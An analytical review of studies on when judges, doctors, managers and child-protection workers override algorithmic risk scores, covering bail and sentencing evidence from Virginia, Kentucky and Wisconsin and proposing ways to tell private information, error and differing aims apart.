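The better judges were similar to the others in experience and politics but much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. They overrode the tool about as often as the others, and for defendants with similar records. To test whether private information explained the difference in performance, the researchers built a model to predict each group's decisions from the recorded facts alone. Each model reproduces how the judges use the record but leaves out everything else they know. The other judges did worse than their model, while the better judges did better than theirs, so what the better judges knew beyond the record was helping them.

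The weaker judges were therefore also responding to something outside the record, and it made their decisions worse. They gave too much weight to an out-of-state address and too little to the warning signs that pretrial officers had noted. After hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release, they detained more low-risk defendants, with no detectable change in misconduct. In a survey about setting money bail, they put far more weight than the better judges on demographic factors such as race, and less on mental health, drug use and financial resources.

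Different aims are a less likely explanation in this court, because the law allows its bail judges to consider only the risk of misconduct. The results were also similar for missed hearings and new arrests taken separately, and within groups defined by age, race or the seriousness of the charge. If some judges pursued other aims anyway, they still did worse at the task the law gave them.

These judges had little chance to learn anything new about a defendant, though. They usually decided from a written report before the video hearing, which lasted less than five minutes, and they seldom asked the defendant anything. The study is therefore strong evidence about quick overrides made on paper, but much weaker evidence about overrides by an official who has spent half an hour with a claimant.

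A court also cannot use this result to decide which judges to trust. Ten percent is about six of the 62 judges, and the estimates for individual judges are too imprecise to identify them reliably. Angelova and colleagues suggest teaching the other judges to consider the information the best ones use, such as a defendant's ability to pay, but nobody has yet shown that judges can learn this.

### Mercy for the young in Virginia

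Sentencing differs from bail because the law lets a judge consider more than risk. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) studied the Virginia score that Ge and colleagues later used in their simulation. Virginia uses it to recommend an alternative to jail or prison for nonviolent offenders who score below a cut-off. They compared defendants eligible for scoring with those who were not, before and after the state introduced the score.

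The score clearly influenced judges. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019 draft) found that defendants just below the cut-off were 6 percentage points less likely to be incarcerated than those just above it, and that their sentences were about 23% shorter. But judges seem to have offset this leniency by being harsher towards everyone else. Figures in the *Online Appendix* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2023), which cover about 64,700 cases, show that incarceration rose by 1.0 point and reconviction for a felony within three years by 0.8 points, though neither change is distinguishable from zero.

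Judges followed fewer than half of the recommendations to keep someone out of jail, and their departures varied with the defendant's age, sex and race. The appendix compares defendants with the same score and the same recommended sentence under the state's guidelines, and adjusts for differences between judges. Defendants under 23 received sentences about 23% shorter than older defendants, and women about 12% shorter than men. Black defendants received sentences about 13% longer than defendants of other races.

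Private information about risk is a poor explanation for judges' leniency towards young people, who reoffend more often than older people. Stevenson and Doleac tested part of this explanation by adding a second risk score built from a wider set of recorded facts. This should have shrunk the differences if judges were responding to risks in the file that the official tool missed, but it barely changed them. The judges may also have made errors, but courts have long treated youth as a reason for leniency because they consider young people less to blame, and every state has a separate justice system for juveniles. The judges were probably acting on a value that the score left out.

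The judges' discretion also produced the longer sentences for Black defendants, which no accepted aim of sentencing would justify, though unrecorded facts about the offences might account for some of the difference. Removing that discretion would remove both the mercy and the disparity, so the overall effect would depend on what replaced it.

Stevenson and Doleac simulated this with several definitions of full compliance. The table shows the estimated percentage-point change in the share of eligible defendants who are locked up, and the additional change for those under 23.

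| Low-risk defendants get | Other defendants get | Change in incarceration | Additional change, under 23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No time | Their actual sentence | −19 | +12 |
| No time, or 12 months in jail if the guidelines said prison | Their actual sentence | −7 | +8 |
| The same as in the row above | The average for their score and guidelines | +5 | +11 |
| No time | The average for their score and guidelines | −7 | +16 |

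The increase in the third row is probably an artefact. An average sentence is almost never zero, so nearly everyone who receives one counts as locked up. The first two rows are a better guide, and suggest that judges would have locked up fewer people if they had followed the algorithm. In every row, young defendants do worse relative to older ones. With the discretion that judges actually had, the relative increase for the young was about 4 points. The estimated effects on the racial gap in incarceration ran from −2 to +3 points and could all be due to chance.

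Virginia might not have been much safer if judges had always followed the tool, either. In a randomly chosen pair of people, one who reoffended and one who did not, the tool gave the reoffender a higher score only 58% of the time. The researchers' own model, which used more data, did so 59% of the time. They did not try to estimate how much crime full compliance would have prevented, because nobody knows what the people in prison would have done outside it.

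Judges also used the score less over time. In the early years they kept 45% to 50% of low-risk defendants out of jail, but later only 35% to 40%. In a survey the 2019 draft cites, about half of Virginia's judges said they always or almost always considered the score, and 38% said they relied mainly on their own experience.

### Advice that protects the judge

In 2011, Kentucky began recommending that judges release defendants with low or moderate risk scores without money bail. Stevenson and Doleac (2018) calculated that full compliance would have raised the release rate for these defendants by 37 percentage points. The rate actually rose by 4 points, from 63% to 67%. The Intercept (2020) reported that more than half of the initial improvement had disappeared by the beginning of 2016. Kentucky did not penalize judges who ignored the scores, and nobody checked how judges used them.

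The law did change some decisions, and how it did so is relevant to the third explanation. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, notes that Kentucky judges could already see each defendant's risk level before the law took effect. In June 2011, the law added a recommendation for defendants with low or moderate risk levels. If judges had used the algorithm only to estimate risk, the recommendation should have made no difference.

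Decisions to set no money bail became about 50% more common for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants, compared with the trend for high-risk ones. Some of this increase came from judges who had not looked at the risk levels until the law required it. Albright estimates that judges had used the levels in about 80% of cases before then. After accounting for the other 20%, the recommendation alone raised lenient decisions by 4.6 to 6.2 percentage points for defendants near the cut-off, from a base of 16%.

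A second test covered people charged with misdemeanours who had no risk factors. Lenient decisions rose by about 15 percentage points for them too, from 66%, even though a judge hardly needs a score to see that they are low-risk.

Albright's explanation is that a recommendation lets judges share the blame. If a released defendant commits a crime, the judge can say that she followed official advice. Evidence from Virginia's separate tool for sex offenders is consistent with this. The tool could only recommend allowing longer sentences, but sentences for rape became about 24% shorter once it was in use. Several judges told Stevenson and Doleac that a low score gave them a second opinion to point to. Recommendations may also have affected decisions at US Immigration and Customs Enforcement. Albright cites work by Hausman in which release rates fell by half after the agency's tool stopped recommending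 release, though the tool's predictions changed at the same time.

An official can therefore depart from the law's aim to protect herself, which is harder to defend than doing so out of mercy. A judge may have been detaining people she thought safe because she feared bad publicity. A lenient recommendation then moves her closer to the law's aim, though a harsh one could just as easily move her away from it.

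*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2024 draft) analysed 142,089 cases and found that the recommendation raised the rate of lenient decisions by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants and 9.4 for Black defendants. Before the law took effect, Black and white defendants with low or moderate risk scores received lenient bail at similar rates. Afterwards, white defendants were about 10 percentage points more likely to receive it, and the gap appeared even between defendants with identical scores.

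Black defendants had higher scores on average, so some gap would have appeared even if judges had followed the tool in every case. Albright estimates that this gap would have been 3.3 points across all defendants, while the actual gap was 9.3. By this measure, judges' discretion made outcomes less equal than they would have been under the algorithm alone.

Most of the difference arose because judges in areas with more Black defendants were less likely to follow the recommendation for defendants of any race, as in the earlier example of a rural and an urban county. Albright suggests that official advice gave judges less political cover in racially mixed areas, which would mean that the gap came from the judges' aims. The data don't show the judges' reasons, and the judges could also have believed that the tool was less reliable where they worked. The estimate deserves some caution because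 the 2025 version of the paper leaves the racial comparison out of its abstract and conclusion.

### A randomised trial in Wisconsin

Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, describe what they believe is the first randomised trial of a modern risk score in court. The Public Safety Assessment rates the risk that a defendant will miss court, commit a new crime or commit a violent crime. In Dane County, Wisconsin, staff calculated it for every case but gave it to the judge only if the case number was even. The judge always had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest, and sometimes heard from the lawyers about the defendant's job and family.

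The table is calculated from the counts for the first year. A signature bond is a release on a written promise to return, with no payment.

| | Judge without the score (943 cases) | Judge with the score (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | 74.8% | 74.4% |
| Missed court | 29.3% | 29.7% |
| New crime | 28.0% | 27.3% |
| New violent crime | 5.2% | 6.3% |

The score had little effect on decisions or on what defendants did afterwards. Random assignment makes this comparison more trustworthy than the ones from Virginia and Kentucky, but the sample is small enough that a change of three or four percentage points in the use of signature bonds could easily go undetected.

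Some smaller effects may have cancelled each other out. Imai and colleagues found hints that the score made the judge more lenient towards women and stricter towards men whom it rated as risky, which would widen the existing gap between the sexes. They found no substantial effect on racial disparity. These results come from small subgroups, and the researchers describe them as suggestive.

They also asked whether the tool's recommendations were sensible. The recommendations appear too severe unless a new crime is much worse than jailing someone unnecessarily. A judge who was more lenient than the tool could have agreed with all its predictions but weighed the two harms differently.

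### Hospitals, employers and child protection

Studies of other professions also find that many departures from advice do harm. Angelova and colleagues review work by Hoffman, Kahn and Li on managers who hired with the help of a recommendation. Managers who overrode more recommendations made worse hires. If they had mostly been acting on useful private information, they should have made better ones.

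Doctors give a more mixed picture. Abaluck and colleagues, whom the same review cites, found that most departures from treatment guidelines for an irregular heartbeat had no justification in measurable differences between patients, and that many physicians did no better than chance. Finkelstein and colleagues found that physicians and their close relatives were less likely than other patients to follow guidelines on medication. People with expert knowledge and every reason to choose well were departing from the advice, which may mean that they knew when it did not apply. (Both studies are about written guidelines, which resemble an algorithm's recommendation but don't adapt to as many facts.)

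Agarwal and colleagues tested professional radiologists with an algorithm's predictions. According to Angelova and colleagues' summary of the results, the predictions made correct decisions more likely on average only when the radiologists also received contextual information about the case. This result is more hopeful for oversight than it may seem, because it suggests that an agency that gives its staff a score but takes away the case file could be removing the information they need to use the score well.

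The most favourable evidence comes from child protection, where a tool's errors provided a natural test. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova studied call workers who decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect an agency should investigate. The tool meant to help them miscalculated some facts about families' earlier contact with the agency and so showed wrong scores. Gupta (2020), in *Research summary*, reports that the workers' decisions aligned more closely with the correct scores than with those on their screens. They referred some low-scoring calls for investigation because other information worried them.

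The comparison is unusually informative because the researchers could work out what the score should have been. A worker who deferred to the tool would have followed the wrong score. The workers could look up the correct history in the agency's records, and they had learned to screen calls before the tool existed. Gupta contrasts them with airline pilots who had to take over from a failed autopilot after too little practice at flying without one. If the workers did well because of their earlier experience, an agency could lose this safeguard as it replaces them with people who have only worked with the tool.

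The study also found that after the tool was introduced, a larger share of the families whom workers referred for investigation received services. This is weaker evidence that combining workers with the tool improved decisions, because other things may have changed over the same period and the agency decides who receives services. Nobody investigates the calls that workers reject, which creates the same missing data problem as in the bail courts.

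Staff also narrowed disparities in the 2025 field experiment on child protection, whereas judges' discretion in Kentucky widened them. The Kentucky judges decided over the phone and nobody checked how they used the scores, but the two settings differ in too many other ways to say whether this explains the contrast.

### Observations that would separate the explanations

Most of these studies record what officials decided and what happened next. That information is not always enough to distinguish the three explanations, as the last row of the table shows. The table describes a judge whose overrides all have a single cause.

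| Observation | Private information | Error | Different aims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her own estimate of the risk when she overrides | Better than the algorithm's | Worse than the algorithm's | About the same |
| Her overrides when she sees only the recorded facts | Fewer, and less useful | May continue | Continue if the record shows what she cares about |
| Her overrides after she learns the true risks | Continue | Should stop | Continue |
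| Misconduct at the same release rate | Lower | Higher | Usually higher |

The simplest addition would be to ask judges for their own estimates of risk. If the judge who released 25 young defendants with a 40% risk of reoffending thought their risk was 20%, she made a mistake, and better information might change her mind. If she thought it was 40% and released them anyway, more training in prediction would be pointless, and the argument should be about whether the law allows her to be more lenient with young defendants. But asking people about risk can make them give it more weight, as Green and Chen found. To check for this, a court could ask for estimates in a random sample of cases and compare the decisions in that sample with the rest.

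Officials could also write down the reason for each override before anyone knows the outcome. The court can check a reason such as "he is starting treatment on Monday", and if it proves reliable, the developer can add it to the tool. People don't always know or admit why they decided something, so researchers would have to compare the stated reasons with the pattern of decisions. For example, if a judge cites treatment programmes only for white defendants, that reason explains at most part of her behaviour.

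A court could distinguish a judge's values from her wish to avoid blame by changing who answers for the result. In randomly chosen months, a panel could review and sign every release that goes against the tool's advice. This should not affect leniency towards young defendants, but it should reduce overrides driven by fear of bad publicity.

Courts, child protection agencies and benefits offices need different ways to estimate the missing outcomes. A court cannot release dangerous people at random to see what they do, so it must rely on comparisons between strict and lenient judges. A child protection agency can do better by investigating a small random sample of the calls its workers rejected, and a benefits office can reopen a random sample of refused claims. If an office refuses 2,000 claims a year and reviews 200 of them thoroughly, it can estimate the share of wrong refusals to within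 about 7 percentage points at worst. It could then compare refusals that followed the tool's advice with those that went against it, although each estimate would be less precise.
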